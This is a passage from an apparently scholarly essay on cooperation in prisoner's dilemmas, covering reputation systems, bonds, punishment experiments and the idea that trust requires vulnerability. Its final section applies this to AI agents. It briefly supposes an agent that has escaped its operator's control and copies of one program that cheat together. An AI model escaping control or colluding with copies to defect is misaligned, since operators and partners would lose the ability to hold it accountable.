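His payoffs would be the same with a partner who had always helped others. If qb is greater than c, he should help both partners, and if it is smaller, he should help neither. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) point out in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* that only someone indifferent between helping and refusing would be willing to treat the two differently. If nobody treats them differently, a bad record has no consequences, so there is no reason to keep a good one.

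### Why Game B is now the easier game

The donation game is unusual because the gain from defecting is the same whatever the partner does. In Game B, Row gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 4 by defecting against a defector. He might therefore accept some damage to his record to protect himself from a likely defector, but not to exploit a cooperator.

Heller and Mohlin worked out when this is enough. They consider a very large population whose members meet in random pairs. Before each game, each player privately sees a few of the partner's past actions towards others, drawn at random from the partner's whole history. Most players are patient and pursue their own interests, but a few are *committed types*, who follow a fixed rule whether or not it benefits them. Heller and Mohlin look for behaviour that remains an equilibrium as the share of committed types shrinks towards zero.

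If players see at least two acts, full cooperation is an equilibrium when g, the temptation, is less than l, the exposure to exploitation. If g is greater than l, universal defection is the only equilibrium, however many acts players see. Full cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium in Game B, where g is 1 and l is 2, but not in Game A, where g is 1 and l is 0.5.

Essentially only one pattern of behaviour can support the cooperation. Players cooperate with a partner if they have seen no defections and defect if they have seen two or more. After seeing exactly one defection, some defect and others cooperate.

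Suppose each player sees two acts and the committed types choose their moves by tossing a coin. Heller and Mohlin calculate this case for a game with g = 1 and l = 3. The same steps for Game B give an equilibrium in which 5 in 26 ordinary players, or about 19%, defect after seeing a single defection. On average, two future partners will see any given act. If Row defects, each of them has about a 19% chance of defecting in response, and he loses R − S = 6 each time one does. On average, he therefore loses 2 × 5/26 × 6, or about 2.31, by defecting, whoever his present partner is.

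He compares this with what he gains immediately. The table uses the same beliefs about the partner for both games:

| What Row has seen | Chance that the partner defects | Gain from defecting, Game A | Gain from defecting, Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No defections** | Almost 0% | 2 | 2 |
| **One defection** | 15% | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| **Two defections** | 50% | 1.5 | 3 |

In Game B, Row cooperates with a partner whose record looks clean, because the gain of 2 from defecting is less than the later loss of 2.31. He defects against a partner who has defected twice, because the gain is then 3. After one defection the gain and the loss are equal, so ordinary players can respond differently.

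In Game A, the gain from defecting falls as the partner becomes more likely to defect. To deter players from defecting against cooperators, the later loss from defecting must be at least 2. But a loss that large would also deter Row from punishing a likely defector, because defecting against one gains him only 1.5. Nobody then has a reason to punish likely defectors, so the later loss disappears and everyone defects.

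When partners change, greater exposure to exploitation helps cooperation by giving people a selfish reason to punish. With a fixed partner, it only makes cooperation riskier to start, because a player who retaliates doesn't have to worry about what third parties will think.

Cooperation isn't guaranteed even in Game B, since universal defection is still an equilibrium. If players see only one of a partner's past acts, someone who always defects still gets T from those who forgive a single defection. Cooperation then also requires g to be below 1, but g is exactly 1 in Game B, so seeing one act isn't enough.

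Similar results hold when some of the assumptions are changed. Heller and Mohlin also studied impatient players who see their partner's most recent acts and can use more complicated strategies. Full cooperation is still impossible when g exceeds l, though they suspect that partial cooperation might be possible. When g is no greater than l, full cooperation is possible if players see at least two acts and δ exceeds l/(1 + l), which is 2/3 in Game B.

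### Knowing how others treated the partner

If people could tell why a player defected, they could excuse those who were punishing a cheat. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule of this kind in 1986. Each player begins in good *standing* and loses it only by defecting against someone in good standing. Row can therefore defect against a known cheat without losing his own good standing.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later identified eight rules that can maintain cooperation, now known as the *leading eight*. Under all of them, a player in good standing who defects against someone in bad standing remains in good standing. The rules differ in some other judgements, such as how to judge someone who cooperates with a player in bad standing. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) describes one of the eight, called Staying, in which a player's reputation does not change after an interaction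 with a partner in bad standing.

These rules require a lot of information. To decide whether Row was right to defect against Column, an observer must know whether Column was in good standing. That may depend on whether Column was right to defect against an earlier partner, and so on back through a long chain of partners.

Suppose observers see what both players did in each sampled game, but not what either had done before. One might expect this to help, but Heller and Mohlin found that cooperation then requires a different condition:

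T − R < (R − S)/2

In words, the temptation must be less than half of what a cooperator loses when the partner defects instead of cooperating. Half that loss is 1.5 in Game A and 3 in Game B, and the temptation is 2 in both, so again only Game B meets the condition.

The reason for the one-half is easiest to see when observers know that a game went badly but not whose fault it was, as when two business partners blame each other. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2, and each later retaliation lowers his payoff by R − S, which is 3 in Game A and 6 in Game B. Retaliation therefore deters him only if his defection provokes, on average, at least two-thirds of a retaliation in Game A or one-third in Game B.

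But his victim's record now shows a conflict too, and observers treat her just as harshly. In Game A, each defection leads to at least 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 further defections. This is more than one, so defection spreads until nearly everyone defects. In Game B, the minimum is 2/3, so players can retaliate often enough to deter cheating while each chain of defections eventually dies out.

When observers can see who did what, the victim no longer gets the blame, but the same condition applies for another reason. In Game A, retaliation would have to be so common that most people seen defecting against a cooperator were ordinary players punishing an earlier defection. Someone seen in a mutual defection would be more likely to be a committed type, so a player would have more reason to defect against that person than against someone who had defected against a cooperator. Deterring exploitation requires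 players to have more reason to defect against the person who defected against a cooperator.

Heller and Mohlin also found a way of sharing information that works in every prisoner's dilemma. Observers see how a player treated cooperators, but not how he treated defectors. A player can then defend himself against a likely defector without damaging his reputation, so Row is willing to punish even in Game A.

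| What players see in at least two past games | Condition for full cooperation | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The partner's acts** | T − R < P − S | No | Yes |
| **Whether both players cooperated** | T − R < (R − S)/2 | No | Yes |
| **Both players' acts** | T − R < (R − S)/2 | No | Yes |
| **The partner's acts towards cooperators only** | None | Yes | Yes |

The two conditions are equivalent in our games only because the temptation equals R − P. Both hold whenever S is below −1. If T were 9 and S were −7, cooperation could survive when players saw only the partner's acts, but not when they saw both players' acts. More information can therefore undermine cooperation, so someone designing a reputation system should consider which acts to leave off the record.

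### How much the form of the record matters

Other researchers have reached more optimistic conclusions about Game A. In 2010 Satoru Takahashi showed that full cooperation can be an equilibrium in any prisoner's dilemma when players see only their partner's past acts. In his construction, every player is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so players are willing to cooperate more often with partners who have better records, although they gain nothing by it.

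Heller and Mohlin show that a few committed types are enough to upset this balance when g and l differ. A partner's record then helps predict the partner's next action, and the gain from defecting depends on that action, so a player can't be indifferent with both a likely cooperator and a likely defector. They also cite experimental evidence that people don't behave as this kind of equilibrium predicts.

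*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) studies equilibria in which each player strictly prefers the prescribed move. The model has no committed types, but records may contain errors and players eventually leave the population. If records contain only a player's own acts and g is at least as large as l, the only such equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Heller and Mohlin's quite different model gives nearly the same dividing line, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

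In the 2021 model, however, a g below l isn't always enough to get close to full cooperation. Either l must also be large enough relative to g, or g itself must be small enough. In some games, some players must also have records that lead them to cooperate even with someone who is about to defect. If these players defected to protect themselves, their records would get worse and too many people would end up permanently distrusted.

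The earlier paper by Clark and colleagues studied an even simpler record, the number of times a player has defected. Two players cooperate if both totals are below some limit, and otherwise both defect. This *tolerant trigger* strategy can sustain cooperation among long-lived players with few errors only if

g < l/(1 + l)

The right-hand side is 1/3 in Game A and 2/3 in Game B, and g is 1 in both, so neither game meets the condition. No game can meet it if the temptation is as large as the gain from mutual cooperation. Even in games that meet it, the share of cooperators can't exceed l/(1 + l) in the limit, which is about 71% when g = 0.5 and l = 2.5.

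The limit is hard to choose. If it is too low, occasional recording errors eventually push most honest players over it, but a limit that is too high lets a player with a clean record defect several times without consequences. Players who are one defection short of the limit must also be willing to defect against someone with a bad record, even though this will ruin their own. Cooperation fails in Game B because of a weakness in this particular rule, since players there can cooperate under Heller and Mohlin's scheme.

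Clark and colleagues (2021) show that cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if each entry in the record also includes the partner's act, players live long enough, and errors are rare. Two players cooperate if both are in good standing; otherwise, both defect. A player loses good standing by defecting against a cooperator, but not when both players defect.

This seems to conflict with Heller and Mohlin's finding that cooperation fails in Game A when observers see both players' acts. The results differ because partners in the 2021 model see each other's full records. A player in bad standing knows that punishment is coming and defects too, so justified punishment always appears as mutual defection. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each player privately sees only a small sample, so a player about to be punished may expect cooperation and cooperate, which makes the punishment look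 like exploitation. Public records therefore have an advantage over even accurate gossip.

The problem is easier to solve when players can refuse to deal with each other. Suppose either player in Game A can walk away, leaving both with 1. Walking away protects Row from a known cheat as well as defecting would, but he is never tempted to walk away from a cooperator, from whom he could get 3. The community can therefore leave refusals off the record and penalise only defections. Clark and colleagues show that simple records are then enough, whatever g and l are.

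### Private and mistaken judgements

Standing works best when everyone agrees about who is in good standing, but in practice people hear different stories and form their own opinions. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, calls the resulting problem the punishment dilemma. If Row thinks Column is a cheat and refuses to help her, observers who think well of her will conclude that Row is the cheat. Some of them then refuse to help him, which damages their own reputations with anyone who still trusts him. Eventually, honest players may have reputations little better than those of unconditional defectors.

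Image scoring avoids these disagreements about motives, because it judges only the act. But it copes badly with simple errors. Suppose each observer sees every act but mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse, with probability e. If everyone helps only those they think well of, and a share h of opinions are currently good, a share h of acts will be helpful. After everyone has acted once, the share of good opinions is

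h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e

This equals h only when h is one-half. However rare errors are, half of all opinions in the community eventually become bad and half of all requests for help are refused. With an error rate of 1%, good opinions fall from 100% to 75% after each person has acted about 34 times. Tit for tat had a similar problem with a fixed partner.

Observers may also lie. Wolitzky discusses a study of eBay by Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels. In 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other, sellers often posted their rating soon after receiving the buyer's, especially when both ratings were negative. This suggests that sellers were retaliating, and a buyer who expected retaliation might have said nothing about a bad seller. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers leave negative ratings for buyers. This removed the threat but also made buyers' records less informative.

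### Judging only those who promised

Krellner and Han propose that observers judge two players' actions only if both players had publicly promised to cooperate. The players make this joint commitment only if each is willing. Every observer then thinks well of a player who cooperates and badly of one who defects.

Row can therefore protect himself from someone he distrusts by making no promise and defecting. Observers no longer need to share his opinion of that person. They only need to know whether there was a promise and whether he kept it. Unlike most contracts, the promise doesn't need anyone to enforce it.

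Krellner and Han tested the idea in simulations of 100 players, who tended to copy those with higher payoffs and occasionally switched strategy at random. Each player had one of three rules for making commitments (always, never, or only with partners of good reputation) and one of three rules for cooperating (always, never, or only after a joint commitment), which gave nine possible strategies. The main simulations began with nobody making commitments or cooperating. Other starting populations, such as a random mix of strategies, led to the same long-run behaviour.

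Cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by b. Making a commitment also lowered a player's payoff. When observers misjudged 1% of acts, cooperation rose above 70% for almost every combination of values in which b − 1 exceeded the loss from committing. With no errors, it was close to 90%. With 5% errors, it was sometimes high but fell considerably when b was much larger than the two losses.

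The most common players were usually "careful promisers", who made commitments only with trusted partners and cooperated only after a commitment. When b was 5.5 and a commitment cost 1, a single careful promiser introduced into a population of defectors had about a 97% chance of taking it over, compared with 1% by luck alone.

Careful promisers didn't remain dominant, because they sometimes misjudged honest people and refused to deal with them. Naive players, who trusted everyone, therefore did slightly better while nearly everyone was honest. Once naive players were common, cheats who made promises and broke them could spread. A single careful cheat had an 87% chance of taking over a population of naive promise-keepers, but almost no chance of taking over a population of careful promisers. After the cheats spread, careful promisers became common again.

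This cycle explains the odd result that cooperation fell somewhat when the benefit was very large compared with the cost of commitment. Players lost more from mistaken refusals, and naive players became more common. Krellner and Han suggest that spending more on a commitment might sometimes help, as couples do on extravagant weddings. Their players couldn't choose how much to spend, so the simulations don't show that anyone would be willing to spend more.

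The simulations used a game in which g equals l, but the idea should also apply to Games A and B. Suppose nearly everyone is a careful promiser, making a commitment reduces each player's payoff by 1, and 5% of opinions are wrong. Two honest players trust each other with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Each gets 3 − 1 = 2 if they do and 1 if they don't, because they then defect, for an average of about 1.90. A careful cheat makes a commitment only about 5% of the time, because his partners rarely trust him. He gets 5 − 1 = 4 when he does and 1 when he doesn't, for an average of about 1.14. Neither average depends on S as long as cheats are rare. Reputation therefore supports cooperation as easily in Game A as in Game B, because a player who wants to punish can decline to promise.

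The most important assumption is that everybody knows, without error, whether two players made a commitment. This is reasonable for a wedding or a signed treaty but much less so for a private understanding. The model also assumes that everyone sees every act. Krellner and Han expect cooperation to suffer if either assumption fails. Another weakness is that a player whom nobody trusts can't recover unless someone naive is willing to make a commitment with him. Giving players credit for cooperating without a commitment might solve this, but Krellner and Han haven't tested it.

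### Starting again under a new name

A bad reputation deters cheating only if the cheat can't escape it. On many websites, anyone with poor ratings can open a new account, a problem Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied in 2001. As Wolitzky explains, a player who can change names need never do worse than a newcomer. To deter such a player from cheating, the community must make being a newcomer unpleasant, even for honest people.

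One way to do this is to require newcomers to cooperate while established players sometimes defect against them. Suppose this lasts for one round, newcomers are rare and δ is 0.9. If established players defect against newcomers with probability x, someone who cheats and changes his name expects to lose 3x in the next round of Game A or 6x in Game B. To offset the temptation of 2, x must be at least 2/(0.9 × 3), or about 74%, in Game A and 2/(0.9 × 6), or about 37%, in Game B.

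A cheat might also avoid the dues by defecting as a newcomer and changing his name after every round. In Game A, the 74% rate is already high enough to deter this. In Game B, x has to rise to 59%, because a newcomer who cooperates has so much to lose.

| One round of dues, δ = 0.9 | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| **How often established players must defect against newcomers** | 74% | 59% |
| **Honest newcomer's expected payoff in the first round** | 0.78 | −0.53 |
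| **Loss compared with mutual cooperation** | 2.22 | 3.53 |

Greater exposure to exploitation helped in Game B when people needed a reason to punish, but here it makes honest newcomers lose more. A registration fee of 2.22 would deter cheating in both games, since a cheat would have to pay it again in the next round and 0.9 × 2.22 is about 2. The fee is no more than a newcomer loses through the dues in Game A, and much less than in Game B. If the site returns the fee to members who leave with a good record, it works like the bonds discussed earlier and has the same drawback for honest people who can't afford it.

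Mistakes reduce payoffs further. An honest player who gets a bad record by accident has to accept the punishment or start again as a newcomer, and the community can't make either option easier for him without also making it easier for cheats. Friedman and Resnick showed that when mistakes are possible, easily replaced identities limit average payoffs, however patient the players are. Making names harder to replace, for example by allowing each person only one account, would reduce this loss, but people would have to give up some anonymity.

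## Judging whether cooperation requires vulnerability

The claim that cooperation always requires vulnerability needs separate tests for exposure to exploitation and exposure to retaliation, because a player can be exposed to one without the other. Some writers on trust have claimed something close to it, and cases like the following make it plausible. Someone who trades under a permanent name is safer to deal with than someone who can open a new account, because he is easier to punish. Players who post bonds also attract partners by giving themselves more to lose.

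### The case for vulnerability

Researchers who study organisations often define trust in terms of vulnerability. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable here means having something important to lose. *Not so different after all* (Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues, 1998) compares how different disciplines use the word "trust" and settles on a similar definition, in which a person who trusts intends to accept vulnerability because she expects good intentions or behaviour from someone else.

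The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), uses this second definition to argue that voluntary cooperation requires trust. A partner might contribute less than their share or take too much of the rewards, so anyone who cooperates voluntarily must accept that risk and be confident that the partner will do neither. If a credible threat of punishment removes the risk, Kuipers calls the cooperation coerced. He also worries that people who choose their actions with models that leave trust out will exploit their partners when that is the best choice under their model. Others would then become less willing to cooperate, and their society would be less able to deal with threats such as climate change.

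Mayer and colleagues point out that a company with self-directed teams can't watch every employee, so trust has to replace supervision. They also quote the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who warned that coercion may secure cooperation in some acts but make betrayal more likely in others.

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the premise that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Even the strongest person is therefore vulnerable, and without a government each person has reason to fear the others and to attack first. A person who gave up the right to use force while others kept theirs would "expose himself to prey". Hobbes thought that promises bind people only through fear of "some evil consequence" of breaking them.

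Hobbes therefore treats exposure to exploitation as the obstacle to peace and exposure to retaliation as the remedy. Kuipers, by contrast, says that cooperation requires people to accept vulnerability, by which he means exposure to exploitation.

### Cooperating without risking exploitation

Mayer and colleagues deny that cooperation requires trust. An employee might work with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. She might also cooperate because she has nothing important at stake, or because she knows that his own interests will lead him to do what she wants. They write that her vulnerability is "minimal or absent" in all these cases.

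The prisoner's dilemma is a harder test, because its payoffs always expose a cooperator to exploitation. Even here, a player can cooperate safely by cooperating conditionally. If Row uses an enforceable contract to match Column's move, a suitable mediator, or a program like FairBot, Row gets at least 1 whatever Column does, even though Game B's table still includes the payoff of −3.

Kuipers could call this coerced cooperation, since Column knows that Row will defect if she does. But Column can refuse to cooperate and still get 1, as she would have without the contract. She cooperates because she prefers 3. If any protection against exploitation makes cooperation coerced, then voluntary cooperation requires vulnerability by definition. Kuipers's premise that cooperation *often* involves vulnerability also doesn't establish that voluntary cooperation always does.

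A better reply is that some risk remains, because Row must now rely on the court, the mediator or the code. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the contract fails and leaves him cooperating with a defector in Game B. He would then get 4 less than from mutual defection, so his expected loss is 0.04. No real contract or computer is perfectly reliable, so people who cooperate will probably always run some risk of this kind.

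This risk doesn't help them to cooperate. Row becomes more willing to sign as the chance of failure falls, and would be most willing if it were zero. Relying on a court or a program also isn't trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because their definition covers only a party who seems to act by choice. Kuipers accepts that people speak of trusting a rope or a sensor, but he treats this as a different use of the word.

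Accepting a risk could still help by changing how the partner feels. Bruni and Tufano (2016), in *The Value of Vulnerability*, tested this with 208 students in Milan, who played in pairs with 5 tokens each. One student chose how many tokens to send, and the partner received three times that number. The partner then chose how many to send back, and that amount was also tripled. The students played three such games with different partners. In one version, the first movers in the second and third games learned whether their new partner had acted fairly in the first game, and the partner knew they had this information.

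In the third game, second movers stated how much they would return for each amount they might receive. They offered an average of 1.96 tokens if the first mover knew their record and 1.47 if not. Bruni and Tufano conclude that people respond well when someone knowingly takes the risk of trusting them. But the information was about the second movers' own past conduct, so some may have offered more out of embarrassment or to make a better impression. Four earlier studies that Bruni and Tufano discuss found no significant effect of the first mover's exposure. If their interpretation is right, a conspicuous risk can encourage cooperation, but it isn't necessary, since second movers also returned tokens when the first mover didn't know their record.

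### What a would-be defector must have to lose

Exposure to retaliation is another matter. Suppose Row cares only about how his choice affects his own payoff, and he is certain that Column will cooperate unless something reveals that he is about to defect. Let x be the total effect of other people's responses on his payoff if he cooperates, and y the total effect if he defects. Both include later rounds, forfeited bonds and any immediate change in what Column does. Row then gets

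R + x if he cooperates

T + y if he defects

He is willing to cooperate only if R + x ≥ T + y, which rearranges to

x − y ≥ T − R

The left-hand side is his exposure to retaliation, which must be at least as large as the temptation, 2 in both Game A and Game B. This result follows from the definitions alone and is not an experimental finding or a published theorem. A reader could dispute it by finding a mistake in the algebra or rejecting the assumption about what Row cares about.

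The devices that sustain cooperation all satisfy the condition, in different ways:

| What deters Row from defecting | His exposure to retaliation |
|---|---|
| **A bond of 2.5 that he would forfeit** | 2.5 |
| **A contract, mediator or program that answers defection with defection** | T − P = 4 |
| **A fixed partner who plays grim trigger, with δ = 0.75** | 6 |
| **New partners who each see two of his past acts (Game B)** | 2.31 |

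These are expected losses, so Row's beliefs also matter. A bluff can deter him as effectively as a real threat until he finds out it is a bluff.

If Row doubts that Column will cooperate, the minimum expected loss needed to make him cooperate changes. If he thinks she will cooperate with probability q whatever he does, he expects to gain 1 + q by defecting in Game A and 4 − 2q in Game B. Doubt therefore lowers the minimum in Game A and raises it in Game B. In Game A, an expected loss of 1.5 could make him cooperate with a partner who is only 50% likely to cooperate. But it wouldn't keep two players cooperating once each was sure the other would cooperate, because each would then gain 2 by defecting. The minimum is above zero in every prisoner's dilemma, whatever q is, because T exceeds R and P exceeds S.

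### Losing a benefit or suffering an injury

Row can lose 2 without anyone harming him. If he defects against a program that answers defection with defection, he gets 1 instead of the 3 he would get by cooperating, but he would also have got 1 if nobody had offered to cooperate. In the repeated game with δ = 0.75, he expects a total of 12 if he and Column always cooperate, and 4 if they always defect. If he defects first and she then defects forever, he expects 5 + 3 = 8. This is 4 more than if he had never met a cooperator, but defecting is still a mistake because losing her future cooperation leaves him with 4 less than if he had kept cooperating.

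Cooperation doesn't require Hobbes's premise that anyone can kill anyone else. A merchant whom nobody could injure or rob would still have a reason to deliver good cloth if his customers would otherwise buy elsewhere. But he must want something that other people can withhold. Every player in a prisoner's dilemma does, because the payoff from mutual cooperation (R) is by definition higher than the payoff from mutual defection (P), though the difference may be too small to offset the temptation to defect.

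Hobbes could answer that people who can take what they want by force don't need anyone to trade with them. This is a good objection, because the threat to stop trading works only if refusing to trade denies the other person the goods. A merchant who could send soldiers to collect his customers' money would lose little by selling them bad cloth, so they might need some way of hurting him.

### Cooperation without retaliation

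The derivation doesn't apply to people who care about their partners. A player who values her partner's payoff more than two-thirds as much as her own cooperates in Game A whatever the partner does, even if nobody could punish her for defecting, though her partner can still exploit her. Guilt can have the same effect, even if nobody else would respond to her cheating, as long as she would feel bad enough to outweigh a gain of 2.

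Players with less concern for their partners may end up in a stag hunt. Schaefer and Sohn report in *Unravelling into war* (2021) that John Rawls and David Gauthier read Hobbes as describing a prisoner's dilemma, while Michael Moehler prefers a stag hunt, which he calls an assurance game. In a stag hunt R exceeds T, so the minimum exposure to retaliation is zero when each player is certain that the other will cooperate. The players may still fight because each fears that the other will attack.

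Schaefer and Sohn think both games are too simple, because people differ in how aggressive they are and can't be sure how aggressive others are. In their own model, people care how much they have compared with others, and nobody knows how much anyone else cares. They aim to show that this uncertainty can destroy trust and lead to war even when nobody enjoys conquest for its own sake. If peaceful people are in this position, making them less vulnerable to exploitation may do more good than threatening to punish them.

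Reasoning from similarity is another exception. A player who treats his own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose may cooperate even though nobody will respond to what he does. A causal decision theorist would still need to face a loss of at least 2 for defecting before he would cooperate.

Some cooperation is also built in. A program that always cooperates isn't exposed to retaliation, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what it could gain by defecting. Kuipers mentions the internet's routing protocols, which people sometimes describe as cooperating. He doesn't count this as cooperation, because the parts of the network have too little freedom to be agents with goals of their own. This is a reasonable use of the word, but a designer who only wants the parts to work together may not need to give them that freedom.

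### When one side has less to lose

Games A and B treat both players alike, but in practice one of them often needs cooperation much less. Suppose a strong player gets 2.9 from mutual defection instead of 1, perhaps because he can manage nearly as well alone, while everything else stays the same. He now gains only 0.1 from mutual cooperation. His grim-trigger threshold is

(5 − 3)/(5 − 2.9) = 2/2.1, or about 0.95

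The weak player's threshold is still 0.50. The relationship must last 21 rounds on average for the strong player to have enough reason to cooperate, but only two for the weak player. If the strong player thinks the weak player is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, he needs a δ of 0.98 in Game A and almost 0.99 in Game B.

The weak player could offer him better terms. In Game A, she might agree to cooperate every round while he defects every other round, with both defecting permanently if either breaks the agreement. On average he gets 4 and she gets 1.5. His threshold falls to about 0.60, but hers rises to about 0.84, because she now has less to lose by cheating him. The arrangement works for δ between 0.84 and 0.95, where equal terms would fail. She wouldn't accept the same terms in Game B, where she would average 0 and could get 1 by defecting.

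A conditional contract is less sensitive to the difference in power. The strong player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2.9 if both defect, so he should still sign unless there is a fee of more than 0.1. If he gets more than 3 from mutual defection, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and he has no reason to accept mutual cooperation unless the weak player pays him.

Weak players might try to protect themselves by acting together. Suppose ten of them each play Game A with the strong player every round and agree that, if he cheats one, all ten will stop cooperating. If he cheated one, he would then lose 1 in every later round instead of 0.1. But he could cheat all ten at once and gain 20 instead of 2, so his threshold would still be about 0.95. Hobbes's weak people can protect themselves more effectively by joining forces to attack. If their combined resistance reduces what the strong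 player gets from conflict to 1, his threshold returns to 0.50.

### Unequal power to punish

Two experiments at University College London examined a different inequality, in which some players could punish more severely than others. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) reports the first, in which 120 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2. After each round, a player could give up 1 unit to punish the partner, who lost 1 unit if the punisher was weak and 4 if the punisher was strong. Everyone played one game with a partner of the same type and one with a partner of the other type. The games lasted 50 rounds, but players knew only that there would be between 20 and 100, and they could sit out any round.

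Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) describe the second experiment in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*. It also had 120 participants, but this time players chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Both earned more the longer they cooperated, but whoever stopped first received a bonus of 6 units. A strong player's punishment took 6 units from the partner.

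| | Cooperative choices, first experiment | Median cooperation in seconds, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak player, weak partner** | 70% | 2.51 |
| **Weak player, strong partner** | 77% | 3.32 |
| **Strong player, weak partner** | 78% | 3.24 |
| **Strong player, strong partner** | 84% | 3.85 |

In both experiments, players of each type cooperated more with a strong partner, as we would expect if greater exposure to retaliation encourages cooperation. In the first experiment, strong players who had cooperated punished weak defectors 59% of the time. The average penalty was therefore 0.59 × 4, or about 2.4, slightly more than the temptation of 2.

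Strong players cooperated with weak partners 78% of the time, even though a weak cooperator punished a strong defector only 31% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.31. Defecting still risked losing the partner's future cooperation, which may have mattered far more than the penalty. Concern for the partner could also explain some of their cooperation.

Actual punishment seemed to do little good. In the first experiment, weak players who had defected against a cooperator cooperated in the next round 35% of the time after a punishment and 43% of the time without one. Among strong players with strong partners, the figures were 22% and 71%. Players who were punished may have been more stubborn to begin with, so this comparison doesn't prove that punishment made them less cooperative, but it provides no evidence that punishment reformed them. A partner's cooperation was much more clearly associated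 with better behaviour. Defectors switched to cooperating 48% of the time if their partner had just cooperated, but only 10% if the partner had defected.

In the second experiment, punishment again had no discernible effect on cooperation in the next round, and players of both types sometimes retaliated. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment from a strong partner might deter people even though actual punishment doesn't help. This needs further testing, because the statistical support for the differences between partners was fairly weak in this experiment. Bone and colleagues also note that a cheat could still be ahead of the partner who punished him at the end of a round, which might satisfy someone who mainly wanted to win.

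In the first experiment, weak players sat out 19% of rounds with a strong partner, compared with 12% of rounds with a weak one. This option to leave limits how far a strong player can use the power to punish. Neither experiment gave strong players a higher payoff from mutual defection, so the results don't show how people would behave if one side had little need to cooperate.

### People with nothing to offer

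Gauthier tried to base morality on bargains that benefit everyone who takes part. Critics object that such bargains leave powerless people unprotected. If a strong person gains more by exploiting someone than by cooperating with her, mutual advantage gives him no reason to stop. Someone who is severely disabled may have little to offer in exchange, and people not yet born can neither reward nor punish those alive today.

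Gauthier replies that a fair bargain can't start from what people have seized. He adopts a principle he calls the Lockean proviso, after the philosopher John Locke. Roughly, people may not improve their own position by making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction. Suppose the strong player's 2.9 consists of 1 he could produce alone and 1.9 he takes from the weak player by force. The proviso excludes the 1.9, so the bargain should start from 1. Gauthier thinks rational people will refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't accept such a starting point.

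But excluding the 1.9 from the bargain doesn't take it away from the strong player. If he can still get 2.9 when the weak player refuses to cooperate, her refusal lowers his payoff by only 0.1 per round, and his threshold is still 0.95, however unfair his advantage is. The proviso may be a good principle of fairness, but it gives a self-interested strong player a reason to hold back only if others can make his use of force less profitable.

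The proviso also applies only between people who intend to cooperate, so it doesn't protect someone whose cooperation nobody wants. Gauthier hopes that people who benefit from working together will come to care about each other. This may well happen among friends and colleagues, but it depends on human psychology and helps least the people the arrangement leaves out. Their safety depends on people who care about them without expecting anything in return, or on someone powerful enough to punish those who would harm them.

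## Applying the conditions to artificial agents

When a software agent cheats, the loss may fall on its *operator*, the person or company that runs it, and not on the agent that made the choice. If a company's purchasing agent breaks a contract, the court orders the company to pay damages, and the agent loses nothing unless the company replaces it. For artificial agents we therefore have to ask which of the two bears the loss.

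### Agents and their operators

An operator's loss can deter an agent that cares about its operator's money. Suppose an agent playing Game A treats each unit its operator loses as a loss of 0.4 units of its own. A bond posted by the operator must then exceed 5 to offset the temptation of 2. If the agent doesn't care about its operator's money, no bond the operator posts is large enough to deter it.

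The loss can also influence the operator's choice of agent, since an operator that would forfeit 2.5 every time its agent defected has good reason to pick or train one that cooperates. The operator is then the real player, and the usual conditions apply to its payoffs. But the operator must be able to predict what its agent will do, which is hard with a new model.

Contracts and bonds adapt to software fairly easily as long as there is an operator to hold responsible. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems have neither rights nor duties under current law and belong to the companies that create them. An agent therefore has no property to forfeit, so its victim has to sue the operator or collect a deposit the operator paid. If the agent has escaped its operator's control, the victim has nobody to sue.

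An artificial agent can show its code, which a person can't, but the partner must still check that this is the code that runs. If it isn't, the partner bears the loss. The agent's operator could reassure the partner by posting a bond that it forfeits if an inspector finds different code running.

In repeated play, an agent and its operator can have different δs, because the operator may replace the agent before the later rounds. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round, but also a 30% chance that the operator will replace the agent first. If the agent cares only about its own payoffs, its δ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while its operator's is 0.9. The agent's δ is above the equilibrium threshold of 0.50 in both games, but below Game B's risk-dominance threshold of 0.75. An agent that starts every session with no memory also can't punish a partner for defecting in an earlier session.

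An operator that runs many copies of an agent can lose much more than it gains when one copy cheats. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each playing Game A with a different partner. If one copy cheats and two of the other partners hear about it and stop cooperating, the company gains 2 but loses 4 in the next round alone. However, copies of the same program are likely to cheat together. If they all do, the company gains 2,000 at once, and each partner's retaliation offsets only the gain from cheating that partner, so the threshold for δ is still 1/2.

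Since an agent can easily change its name, a record of past conduct is more useful if it is tied to an operator who can't easily change theirs. The record should also show when the operator updated the agent, because the agent may behave differently after an update.

### When the partner may be a copy

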